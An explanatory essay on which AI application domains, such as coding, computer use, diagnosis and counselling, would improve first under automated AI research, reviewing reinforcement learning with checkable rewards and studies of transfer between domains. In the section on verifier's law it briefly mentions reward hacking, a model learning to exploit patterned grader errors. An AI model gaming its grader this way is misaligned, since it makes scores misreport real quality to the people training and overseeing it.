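# Which applications of AI would change first if AI research were automated?

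## What is being forecast?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of improving AI systems, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. By 2026 it was routine at the leading AI companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showing that the share of its research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Many researchers expect this automation to speed up AI progress, but it is less clear where the faster progress would show up. Application domains, the fields of work in which people outside AI companies use AI, include software, law, medicine and teaching, and they may not all gain at the same rate.

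A coding assistant and a counselling chatbot illustrate the range of AI applications. The coding assistant takes a request for a change to a program, edits the files and runs the program's tests. The chatbot talks, perhaps for weeks, with someone who is anxious or grieving. Software is a checkable domain because the tests either pass or fail, so a machine can judge most of the coding assistant's results correctly, quickly and cheaply. Counselling is a soft-feedback domain because no such test exists for a session. People judge its quality by opinion, or wait months to see whether the client is better, and by then a new job or prescription may explain the change. The forecast is about which of the two products would change first, and by how much, if AI research suddenly began to run several times faster.

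"By how much" needs a baseline, since both products would improve without automation. If automation made both domains progress five times as fast, their order would stay the same but the gap would shrink. A chatbot that was due to reach some standard two years after the coding assistant would reach it about five months after. Automation favours one domain only if it speeds up that domain more than the other. A forecast that coding will come first could therefore be correct just because coding is already ahead, even if automation speeds up both domains equally.

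### Degrees of automation

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on automating AI research in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings. It defines automation as any use of AI that accelerates the scientific and engineering work of improving AI, up to "full automation", where AI systems drive the entire process. The definition is deliberately wide enough to include a programmer who accepts suggested lines of code. It does not sharply separate helping a researcher from replacing one, because real workflows mix the two.

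To mark the degrees in between, Toner and colleagues rank the work roughly by how difficult it is for AI. The easiest is software and hardware engineering, which includes coding, debugging and running computing clusters. Next come conducting experiments, then ideation (proposing experiments and interpreting their results), and finally strategy and leadership, which includes choosing a direction and deciding which projects get resources. In mid-2025 most of AI's value came from engineering, but that has since changed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes Claude as matching or beating skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, with large gaps remaining in choosing goals. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) likewise offers preliminary evidence, from two case studies, that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research on their own.

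In 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposed a different scale, which measures how much progress would continue without people. AI reaches "adequacy" in a field when it can make any progress at all without humans. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow the field more than removing the humans would, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would speed the field up, as in chess. Cotra's test for full automation of AI research is somewhat beyond parity. It is met if the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) would slow by less than 25%. Cotra says this threshold is arbitrary, and thought in 2026 that AI had probably not reached even adequacy in AI research, though it was close. This scale and the ladder can give different results, because a company might use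 AI on every rung and still stop making progress within weeks of losing its staff.

People often skip these distinctions in public debate. Researchers at METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, complain that the term "recursive self-improvement" has caused confusion for this reason. Some writers use it for any feedback from better models to further improvement, and others only for growth that is fully autonomous or faster than exponential.

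The degree matters here because a several-fold speed-up is a demanding premise. One of the models that Toner and colleagues describe borrows Amdahl's law from computer science, which says that the parts of a process nobody has accelerated come to limit the whole. If AI takes over a share *p* of the working time and does it *s* times faster, the whole runs

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Let AI do half the work instantly and research only doubles in speed. A fivefold gain needs at least 80% of the work to vanish. A laboratory can of course reorganise around what has become cheap, so the formula is a limit only for a fixed mix of tasks, but it does suggest that "several times faster" means automation well up the ladder.

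Whether research will get there is disputed. Toner and colleagues describe three alternatives to the Amdahl picture: compounding gains that lead to an explosion of capability, compounding gains that fizzle out early, and an "expanding pie" in which progress keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution. The AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether there is a clear, continuous path to automation. The forecast about domains assumes the speed-up happens, but the answer still depends on how it happens. Systems that only write code and run experiments faster will mostly get more out of existing tests. If systems can also tell a promising research idea from a poor one, they have learned a kind of judgement that is hard to check, which makes it easier to believe that they could become good counsellors.

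### Three meanings of "changes first"

"Changes first" can refer to the first large gain in capability (what a system can do when tested), the first wide use, or the first visible effect on jobs, prices or outcomes such as health. These may happen at different times, and their order may differ between applications. The following example uses invented years and adds mathematical proof as a third domain.

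| Domain | Large gain in capability | Wide use | Visible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | year 1 | year 6 | year 8 |
| Coding assistant | year 2 | year 3 | year 7 |
| Counselling chatbot | year 5 | year 4 | year 6 |

Which domain changes first depends on whether "change" means capability, use or effects such as staffing, prices and waiting times. Mathematics leads on capability because a computer can check a proof, but use spreads slowly because few people need proofs. Coding leads on use, with programmers taking up the assistant almost at once. Their employers spend the time saved on more software, so staffing and prices don't move much for years. Counselling leads on effects. The chatbot becomes popular while it is still mediocre because it is free and always available, and once it improves, waiting lists for human counsellors soon shorten.

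There is some evidence for the first column. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed in June 2026 that AI was making faster progress in mathematics than in any other field. There is also a case in which capability seemed to rise without a large economic effect. GDPval, a benchmark from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, sets models realistic tasks from 44 occupations. An Epoch AI essay on AI and jobs recounts that GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts shortly after the benchmark's release, but the economic effects of AI remained muted. One possible reason is slow adoption. Another is that the benchmark tested only part of what the jobs involve. Toner and colleagues point out that GDPval gives a model one attempt at each task, so it misses work in which someone has to build up context or improve a piece through several drafts. To the extent that the second reason is correct, the large gain in capability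 had not fully happened yet.

### How developers make a language model

Both products run on a language model, which developers train in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text, most of it from the internet, and predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability it gives to the tokens that actually came next. A single pretraining run improves the model at Python, contract law and letters of condolence together, because the text contains all of them. In the second stage, post-training, developers train the model on tasks. They give it examples of good answers and reinforce answers that people or other models rate highly. Where answers can be checked automatically, they also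 let the model make many attempts and reinforce the successful ones.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by a large international group of experts, finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. Chan and colleagues partly explain why. They write that after 2028 the internet will probably not produce new text fast enough to sustain the present rate of progress, and that recent gains in mathematics and coding came from models learning from their own attempts. Pretraining improves a broad range of skills almost by accident, while post-training improves the tasks that somebody chose and found a way to score. Any improvement beyond those tasks depends on transfer, the improvement of skills that the training did not target.

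The two products differ even in the pretraining data available for them. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues against the idea that automated research would quickly produce superhuman ability in every field. It notes that text about software largely consists of software, whereas for most other work the internet holds descriptions, commentary and advice. Reed compares training on such material to training a chess program on chess commentary and never on games. Counselling is a milder case because it consists of talk, some of which is online. But records of a whole course of counselling, including the result, are mostly private where they exist at all.

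### Two expectations

One camp expects checkable domains to lead, and to keep leading after AI research speeds up. Reed argues for a strong version of this view. He says that models become good at what they have practised, that AI companies lack the data to practise most things, and that neither simulation nor a better learning algorithm can supply data that nobody has yet generated. In his view, that data comes only from using AI in the economy. A laboratory that improved its models in isolation would raise their scores on its own tests and mistake this for general ability. The essay's title therefore refers to Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure). Chan and colleagues hold a more moderate version. They write that AI agents can rapidly test whether a change to an AI system helps, while advances in a field such as biology might have to rely on slower,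 noisier or more expensive feedback from the world.

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Helen Toner describes sources of unevenness other than grading: the difficulty of getting the relevant context into a form that a model can read, the presence of adversaries, and the need for physical work. Context is easiest to supply for a codebase, which is already text, and harder to supply for counselling, because a counsellor learns a good deal from a client's face and from what the client avoids saying.

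The other camp expects faster research to improve AI in every domain at roughly the same time. On this view, automated researchers would make AI systems better at learning, so a shortage of practice data would matter much less. Cotra expects the resulting systems to pick up new skills with orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. A chatbot built on such a system might learn from a few hundred counselling sessions what now takes hundreds of thousands. Reed, who opposes this view, reports that the scenario *AI 2027* predicts that full automation of coding would lead within a year to systems far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

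In support, Anthropic says that every capability it can measure, including some that feel "squishier", has so far followed the same upward curve. The squishy examples it names are code quality and success on open-ended tasks in its own work, which are very different from counselling. Its other examples are closer. Models once failed to explain why a joke is funny or to reason about what another person believes, and later learned to do both, although neither skill has an obvious automatic check. This is real evidence for broad progress, but how much of it carries over depends on whether those gains came from pretraining, which was always broad, or from the task training that now drives more of the improvement.

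At the CSET workshop, some participants found it self-evident that AI good enough to automate AI research would succeed at many other things, while others thought it would fall far short without costly work to gather data and adapt the systems to each new field. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds the same uncertainty into its models by separating "narrow" capability, at the benchmarks of AI research, from "broad" capability at economically valuable tasks. Both views are compatible with AI eventually surpassing people at most or all work. Toner makes this point about the view that progress will be uneven, and focuses on the order in which capabilities arrive and the time between them.

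Toner and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to two properties. The first is sample efficiency, which is how well a system learns a new task from limited data. Cotra's forecast assumes that automated research would raise it enormously. Reed replies that researchers confined to a datacentre could not tell better learning algorithms from worse ones without varied real problems to test them on. The second is a field's need for serial experimentation, where each trial has to finish before anyone can design the next. Simulation can remove this limit in some fields, including robotics, but nobody yet knows how many others. If improving a counselling method takes ten rounds of trials, and clients need twelve weeks to show whether they are better, the trials take more than two years. Recruiting more clients makes each round more informative but no shorter. A faster researcher would not shorten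 the rounds either, though a good enough one might need fewer of them.

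## Why is a skill easier to train when its results can be checked cheaply?

The tests a programmer uses to check a coding assistant's changes can also train the assistant. In this part of post-training, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns from its own successful attempts. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a review of 2025 that RLVR became the major new stage of training that year (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that models trained this way pick up problem-solving habits, such as splitting a problem into intermediate calculations, without being taught to.

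### One round of RLVR

A round starts with a task, such as a program with a bug and a set of tests that it fails. The model writes several attempts at a repair, say eight, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A grader, meaning whatever scores an attempt, runs the tests and gives each attempt a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail. The training program then changes the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Unlike pretraining, this process doesn't need a correct answer written by a person.

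Over many rounds, training pushes the following quantity up:

E[*r*(*y*)] − β · E[log(*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*))]

Here *y* is an attempt, *r*(*y*) is its reward, and E is the average over tasks and attempts. The model in training produces the attempt with probability *p*(*y*), and the starting model would produce it with probability *p*₀(*y*). The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, with a weight, β, that the developer sets. The penalty is zero while the two models agree and grows as they diverge. Without a restraint like this, a model could lose fluent language or unrelated skills for a slightly higher score. *ProRL*, a method for unusually long training runs, keeps the penalty but from time to time replaces the starting model in it with a more recent version, so that the model in training can keep changing.

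The training program also has to decide how strongly to reinforce each attempt. A popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same task. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as normalising rewards within a group. The result is the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

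Suppose 2 of the 8 repairs pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of passes. Its last column adds up the absolute values of the eight advantages, as a rough measure of how much the model can learn from the group.

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Total size |
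|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.9 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

If none of the eight attempts pass, or all of them do, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The model learns most from tasks it gets right about half the time.

### The number of grades

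A pass or fail grade provides very little information for the work needed to produce it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that pretraining gives a model something to learn from at every token. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can take thousands or even millions of tokens to yield a single bit of information. Training this way therefore requires grading a huge number of attempts.

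A developer who runs ten groups of eight attempts at each of 10,000 tasks has 800,000 attempts to grade. If a test suite takes five seconds to grade each one, a thousand computers finish in a little over an hour. If a specialist takes 15 minutes per attempt, the grading takes 200,000 hours, or a year's work for a hundred people. Toner observes in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that a model that depends on human graders gets only as many attempts as the company can pay people to grade, and that fewer people can grade harder tasks. With automatic grading, the main limit is computing power.

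Slow grading also makes a skill harder to train. A GRPO update needs a grade for every response in the group, so a grade that takes three months delays the update by three months.

Easy checks also help after training, because a finished model can attempt a problem many times and submit only an attempt that passes. Toner gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle in the ARC-AGI benchmark and scored 88%, although OpenAI did not disclose how it picked the answers.

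### Which problems improve

The zero in the first row of the table has a large practical effect. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, Noukhovitch (2026) trained an open model, Olmo 3 7B, on mathematics with RLVR and tested it on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, an American school contest. Noukhovitch labelled a question hard if the starting model failed it in all 32 attempts, and split the rest evenly into a medium group, which began at a 3.8% success rate, and an easy group, which began at 22.7%. The average over all 30 questions rose during training, but most of the rise came from the easy group, and most of the hard questions stayed at zero. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew Effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who have are given more.

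The arithmetic of groups fits this result. At a success rate of 22.7%, a group of eight contains at least one pass 87% of the time. At 3.8% it does so 27% of the time, and at 0.1% less than 1% of the time. (The AIME questions were a test and not training tasks, so these figures only indicate what happens on training problems of similar difficulty.)

In both Noukhovitch's study and a study of code for designing computer chips, a problem needed some initial success before training helped much. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) sorted 156 problems by their success rate before training, and the hardest group, those below 20%, had the biggest average gain. This may seem to contradict Noukhovitch, but the group is wide enough to include a problem at 3.8%, which Noukhovitch would have called medium, and ten of the 156 problems never passed. Easy problems hardly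 changed because they had little room to improve.

More computing power does not necessarily get around this. *POPE* (2026) reports that when the success rate on hard problems is near zero, training stalls even with larger batches or longer runs, while the model keeps improving on easy problems. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested remedies on an artificial task, finding a path through a graph. Rewarding intermediate steps, encouraging varied attempts and identifying more accurately which steps deserved credit all failed if the starting model never produced a correct answer. Adding easier versions of the task eventually enabled the model to solve the original one. So a domain needs tasks at every level of difficulty as well as a way to check results. Software has such tasks, from one-line functions to whole programs.

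A model can get a hard example right on some attempts during training and still fail to learn it. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) found this for a substantial share of hard examples, and existing sampling and optimisation techniques did not fix it.

### New skills or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model anything new or makes it do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) note that some models improve after RLVR when they get one attempt per problem but not when they get many. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 publicly released models with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics. Yang divided each gain into three parts: finishing within the permitted length, being right once finished, and solving problems that the starting model got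 wrong in all eight tries (minus the cases where the reverse happened, to allow for luck). The third part was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four problem sets. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the untrained version solved all of them when given 64 tries at each.

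There is evidence on the other side. In a controlled experiment, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that a trained model could reliably solve, within 16 tries, hard problems that its starting model rarely solved in 1,024. *ProRL* likewise reports strategies that the starting model did not find even with extensive sampling. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), training only on hard problems increased the number of problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts, but the model forgot some easy ones. Training on easy problems shrank the range of problems it could solve. The choice of problems and the length of training may explain some of the disagreement, though Yang's sample includes a later ProRL model and still shows little that is new.

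Reliability alone matters a great deal to which applications change first. A coding assistant that is right nineteen times in twenty can do a job that one right only one time in five can't. But if RLVR mostly strengthens abilities that a model gained in pretraining, the model will start with fewer successes in domains that internet text covers badly, and so gain less from training there even when a perfect check exists.

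### Partial credit

So far every reward has been 1 or 0, and one experiment shows how much such a pass-or-fail verdict can hide. A researcher asked 12 models released over three years to reproduce an AI safety experiment from 2018, in which two programs debate which digit an image shows by taking turns revealing a few pixels to a judge. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction, gave each model three attempts, and counted how many requirements each attempt met. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, so a pass-or-fail verdict made the ability seem to arrive all at once. The counts showed that models had been improving since GPT-3.5. Some failed attempts were nearly correct, including ones where a missing minus sign made the debaters cooperate instead of compete.

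This is one task, and a list of requirements is easiest to write when somebody already knows the right answer, as they did here. But scoring each requirement separately can help training on other tasks too. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail, but one meets nine requirements and the others meet six. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the model learns nothing from the group. With one point per requirement, the best attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. These are the same values as if one attempt had passed and seven had failed, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards.

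In 2023, models' attempts at this task were so poor that a check would have found almost no difference between them, and the task would have looked uncheckable. The researcher concludes that some tasks that look uncheckable today may be in the same position. Better attempts would not solve the problem where people disagree about what a good result is, but the 2023 example is a reason to distrust a flat line on a pass-or-fail chart.

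### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned observations like these into a general claim. Many tasks are easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check, and a website that took engineers years to write can be tried out by anyone in minutes. For other tasks the opposite is true: anybody can invent a diet, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Verifiability has five components:

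1. Agreed truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Speed: a check takes seconds.
3. Scale: many checks can run at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. Graded reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Speed and scale determine how many attempts a developer can grade, and graded reward means giving partial credit, as with the 14 requirements. Noise in the grading can make most rewards wrong when the model rarely succeeds. If the grader is wrong 10% of the time and the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, then out of 1,000 attempts the grader accepts 9 of the 10 right ones and 99 of the 990 wrong ones. Eleven of every twelve attempts it rewards are therefore wrong. If the grader's errors follow a pattern, the model can learn to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking.

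Wei also notes that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. An answer key or a good set of tests may take a long time to write, but afterwards each check takes almost no effort.

A plausible explanation for the law is that training on such tasks can run for many steps, with a lot of feedback at each one. Wei cites AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them automatically and builds on the best. It has produced new mathematical results this way. One of its problems, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size, meets all five conditions.

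The law is still a rule of thumb. "Proportional" can't be taken literally, because nobody has a unit of verifiability. The law also covers only solvable tasks, so a defender can dismiss any checkable task that resists training as not yet solvable. The historical evidence can't show that progress was slower on tasks that are hard to check, because it includes very few of them. Wei observes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that people have proposed, but nearly all of those were easy to check. Wei also says that a benchmark that is hard to check would struggle to become popular.

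The results on starting success rates count against a strict reading of the law. Performance on Noukhovitch's hard questions barely improved, even though they had the same kind of answer and the same grader as the easy ones. Pretraining also improves skills that no grader scores, so the law doesn't imply that uncheckable skills stand still. The law does capture that an easy check removes one large obstacle to training, though others may remain.

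### A definite answer is not always a cheap one

Toner shows that a task suits RLVR when its results are easy to check, although people sometimes describe suitable tasks as those with a right answer. Writing a poem that fits a set of constraints has no single right answer, but it is easy to check whether a given poem meets them. That makes it much better suited to RLVR than predicting whether a certain series of reactions will produce a certain substance, which has a definite answer that someone must run a laboratory experiment to find. The Allen Institute for AI applied the same idea to more ordinary tasks when it trained its Tülu 3 models partly on instructions that a program can verify, such as writing to a certain length or avoiding certain words.

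Many questions in medicine are like the chemical ones. AIhub's *learning from failure to tackle extremely hard problems* (2025) uses the extreme case of a cure for cancer, where any one attempt has almost no chance of success and checking a proposal would take clinical trials. Counselling, like poetry, has a few parts that a program could check. For example, it could check whether a chatbot gave an emergency number to a user who mentioned suicide. But as with the poem, passing that check would be little evidence that the rest was any good.

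### Repeatable practice

Verifier's law has more trouble explaining computer use, in which AI systems operate websites and ordinary programs through the screen, as a person would. The results are often easy to check, such as whether a parcel was ordered. Yet computer use has progressed much more slowly than coding, as Dwarkesh Patel notes in his June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He argues that a domain must also allow repeatable practice, with many parallel attempts from the same starting state, which he calls "grindability". A developer can train a coding model by giving a thousand agents copies of the same unfinished program, but a thousand agents cannot all practise the same checkout on Amazon's real website, because Amazon would detect and block them.

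Karpathy had similarly written in November 2025, in a passage that Willison quotes, that an AI system can practise a task only if the environment is resettable, efficient and rewardable.

GRPO compares attempts that began from the same place, so it can't learn from a situation that occurs only once. The group then has one member, its reward equals the mean, and its advantage is zero. Older methods can learn from such situations because they train a second model to predict the reward and compare each attempt with the prediction. However, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* notes that the second model takes extra computation and makes training less stable.

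Patel extends the argument to building a business, winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election. Each has a clear result, but it arrives after months or years, and nobody can run the same election a thousand times with small changes to find out which decision won it. Companies can avoid this problem for computer use by building copies of common websites and programs, but no such copy is available for an electorate. Building the copies currently takes a lot of labour, and Patel expects rapid progress once AI systems can write accurate ones themselves.

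The explanation is plausible but unproven. Patel gives other possible reasons why computer use lags. Models see far less high-quality visual material than text in pretraining, and an hour of video takes up about as much of a model's working context as a million tokens of text. The essay has no experiment that separates these causes. Patel's argument also depends on present models learning inefficiently. He estimates that they are about a millionth as efficient as people during training, and Cotra expects automated research to greatly reduce this inefficiency.

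### Five domains compared

The table rates five domains on Wei's conditions and on repeatable practice. The ratings are rough judgements, not measurements.

| | Coding | Computer use | Contract review | Diagnosis | Counselling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed truth | High where tests exist | High | Medium: lawyers differ on what is risky | High for many illnesses | Low |
| Speed | Seconds to minutes | Seconds | Seconds with an answer key, otherwise hours | Seconds on old cases, days to years on new ones | Weeks to months |
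| Many checks at once | High | High on copied sites | High with an answer key, otherwise low | High on old cases only | Low |
| Low noise | Medium: tests miss poor design | High for simple errands | Medium | Medium: records contain errors | Low |
| Graded reward | High: share of tests passed | Medium: steps completed | Medium: share of known faults found | Medium: rank of the right illness in a list | Low to medium: symptom questionnaires |
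| Repeatable practice | High | Low on live sites, high on copies | High | Medium | Low with real clients |

Coding and counselling are at opposite ends, and the domains between them have different weaknesses. A thousand copies of a model can review the same contract because it is a text, but there is no agreement about the right result. Toner mentions the quality of legal analysis as a matter of expert judgement. A developer could plant known faults in contracts and reward the model for finding them, but the model would then be practising only on faults that somebody thought to plant. In computer use, people agree about the right result, but models can't practise at that scale on live websites.

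Hospital records of past cases can be used to check a model's diagnoses when a later operation or test settled what the illness was. But the records contain only the answers to questions that doctors asked and the results of tests they ordered. If the model requests a blood test that the patient never had, the training program has no result to give it. It is therefore harder to train a model to decide what to ask or test than to name the illness at the end.

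To train an AI in counselling, a developer could use a language model to play the client and repeat sessions any number of times. Grading the sessions would still require knowing what a good one looks like, and success with the simulated client might not carry over to a real one.

In the same essay, Toner says the outlook depends on where else, beyond mathematics and coding, developers can grade hard problems automatically, and on how much improvement in those areas will spill over into the rest. Automatic grading in more areas would raise ratings in the table, and more spillover would make low ratings matter less. Toner found that machine-learning researchers were often optimistic about both together, while less technical people were usually much more sceptical. Soon after the release of o3, Toner guessed that automatic grading would reach some new domains but only a small proportion of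 what people want from AI. Toner also guessed that spillover would be strong enough for models to become excellent at many other things from smaller sets of hand-made examples, perhaps hundreds or thousands per domain. Toner did not know how broad such a domain could be. One set might cover all the work of a personal assistant, or developers might need separate sets for booking flights and scheduling meetings.

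## Do gains in checkable domains spread to the others?

Toner's second question is how much improvement spills over from automatically graded tasks to others. The answer could be given as a single ratio, the gain in an untrained domain divided by the gain in the trained one. Suppose training raises a model's coding score by 30 points. If the ratio for counselling is 0.8, its counselling score rises by 24 points without any training in counselling. Faster training in coding then speeds up progress in counselling almost as much, and the order in which domains get their own graders hardly matters. If the ratio is 0.1, counselling gains 3 points and needs its own training to improve much, so the forecast depends on which domains get a usable grader first. The ratio can also be negative, because training on one task changes parameters that other skills depend on and may make a model worse at things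 nobody is scoring. Researchers call this forgetting.

### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models trained for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains into other domains. Because these models differed in many ways, the researchers then ran a controlled experiment on one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, using only mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement, rewarding each correct final answer, and another by imitation (supervised fine-tuning), to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger model. Each row of the table gives average scores, in per cent, across four tests.

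| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, coding and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning tasks, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement in the second row, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Huan and colleagues measure transfer with a Transferability Index, the average percentage gain in a group of tests divided by the average percentage gain in mathematics, times 100. Reinforcement scored 79.6 on other reasoning tasks and 29.3 on non-reasoning tasks, but one test dominates each figure, because percentage gains are largest where the starting score is lowest. On ACPBench, a planning test, the model went from 10.7% to 65.4%, while on a medical test it went only from 37.6% to 40.2%. Excluding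 ACPBench lowers the reasoning index to about 15. The non-reasoning index falls to about 5 without a conversation test on which the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Imitation raised the ACPBench score just as much as reinforcement did, so part of the jump may have occurred only because a model fresh from pretraining often fails to answer in the expected form, and almost any further training fixes this.

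The experiment gives better evidence that reinforcement does less damage than imitation. On a test of following instructions, the imitation model fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, while the reinforcement model stayed level at 70.0%. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement had mostly changed how readily the model used logical connectives such as "But" and "So", while imitation had changed its use of many words unrelated to the task. This is probably because reinforcement strengthens some of the model's own attempts, whereas imitation makes its writing more like another model's. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that reinforcement preserved other skills better, but reinforcement's gains outside mathematics were limited.

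Later work makes the size of the spillover look less predictable. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes training two model families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding coding problems to Qwen3's training improved its coding but not all its other skills. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained on mathematical proofs improved at only some kinds of task outside mathematics. All of them became worse than the starting model at carrying out prescribed procedures, which make up a good deal of office work. This may be because the training rewarded valid reasoning and not following detailed instructions.

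### Training on several domains

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Guru, a dataset of 92,000 checkable examples from six domains: mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting a program's output without running it) and reading tables. For each domain, the researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5 on 3,000 examples, then tested it on all six domains. They did this with both the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models. To avoid mistaking better-formatted answers for transfer, they continued each training run until its accuracy stopped rising.

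Models improved at mathematics, coding and science even when they were trained on another domain. They improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless they were trained on those domains directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining text contains a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning brings out knowledge the model already has. They did not test this explanation by varying the pretraining. If this explanation is right, gains spread mostly to domains that the internet already covers well.

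Gains also spread much more to easy tests, such as writing short functions, than to hard tests in the same domain, and hardly at all to the tests with the lowest starting scores. Concentrating on hard problems hurt some other skills. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on mostly difficult mathematics instead of the full range of difficulty, it scored 5.9 points higher on AIME 2024 but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs.

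Training on all six of Guru's domains together worked about as well for each domain as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better. This suggests that a developer can add domains with little conflict between them, provided that each one has a grader. All six do, so the experiment doesn't directly test domains without one, such as counselling.

Two experiments from 2026 with AI agents suggest that gains in coding spread easily to other coding tasks, but much less reliably to anything else. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks built by experts. The model improved on all six outside coding benchmarks, by between 4.7 and 20.0 percentage points. On one of them, which involves building software over several hours, much longer than any training task, it went from completing 1 of 20 tasks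 to 5. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents trained in one kind of environment often did worse in other kinds.

### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports the most relevant experiment for soft-feedback domains, which separates the tasks a model practises on from the kind of grader that scores them. The grader was either a verifier, which checks for a correct answer, or a reward model, which predicts the responses people would prefer. Training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved mathematics and coding almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. Transfer in the opposite direction was weaker. Gains on open-ended tasks levelled off with a verifier, whatever the model practised on, but were larger with a reward model and grew as the practice tasks became more open-ended.

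In this experiment, gains spread more easily from open-ended tasks to checkable ones than the other way round, which counts against the hope that better coding will produce a better counsellor. The experiment covered only single replies, without extended reasoning. Its judges of open-ended quality also learned their preferences from data, as the reward models did, so some of the apparent gain may come from preferences they share.

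### Why benchmark scores rise together

A different kind of evidence comes from comparing many finished models. A model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at coding and science as well. Statisticians describe this pattern with a general factor:

score of model *i* on benchmark *j* = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ · *g*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Each model has one number, *g*, for its general capability. For each benchmark, *a* reflects how easy it is and *b* how strongly its scores depend on *g*. The last term, *e*, is the part of a score that the other terms don't explain. When these remainders are small, a single number per model explains most of the variation in scores. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index relies on this pattern to combine results from many benchmarks into one score.

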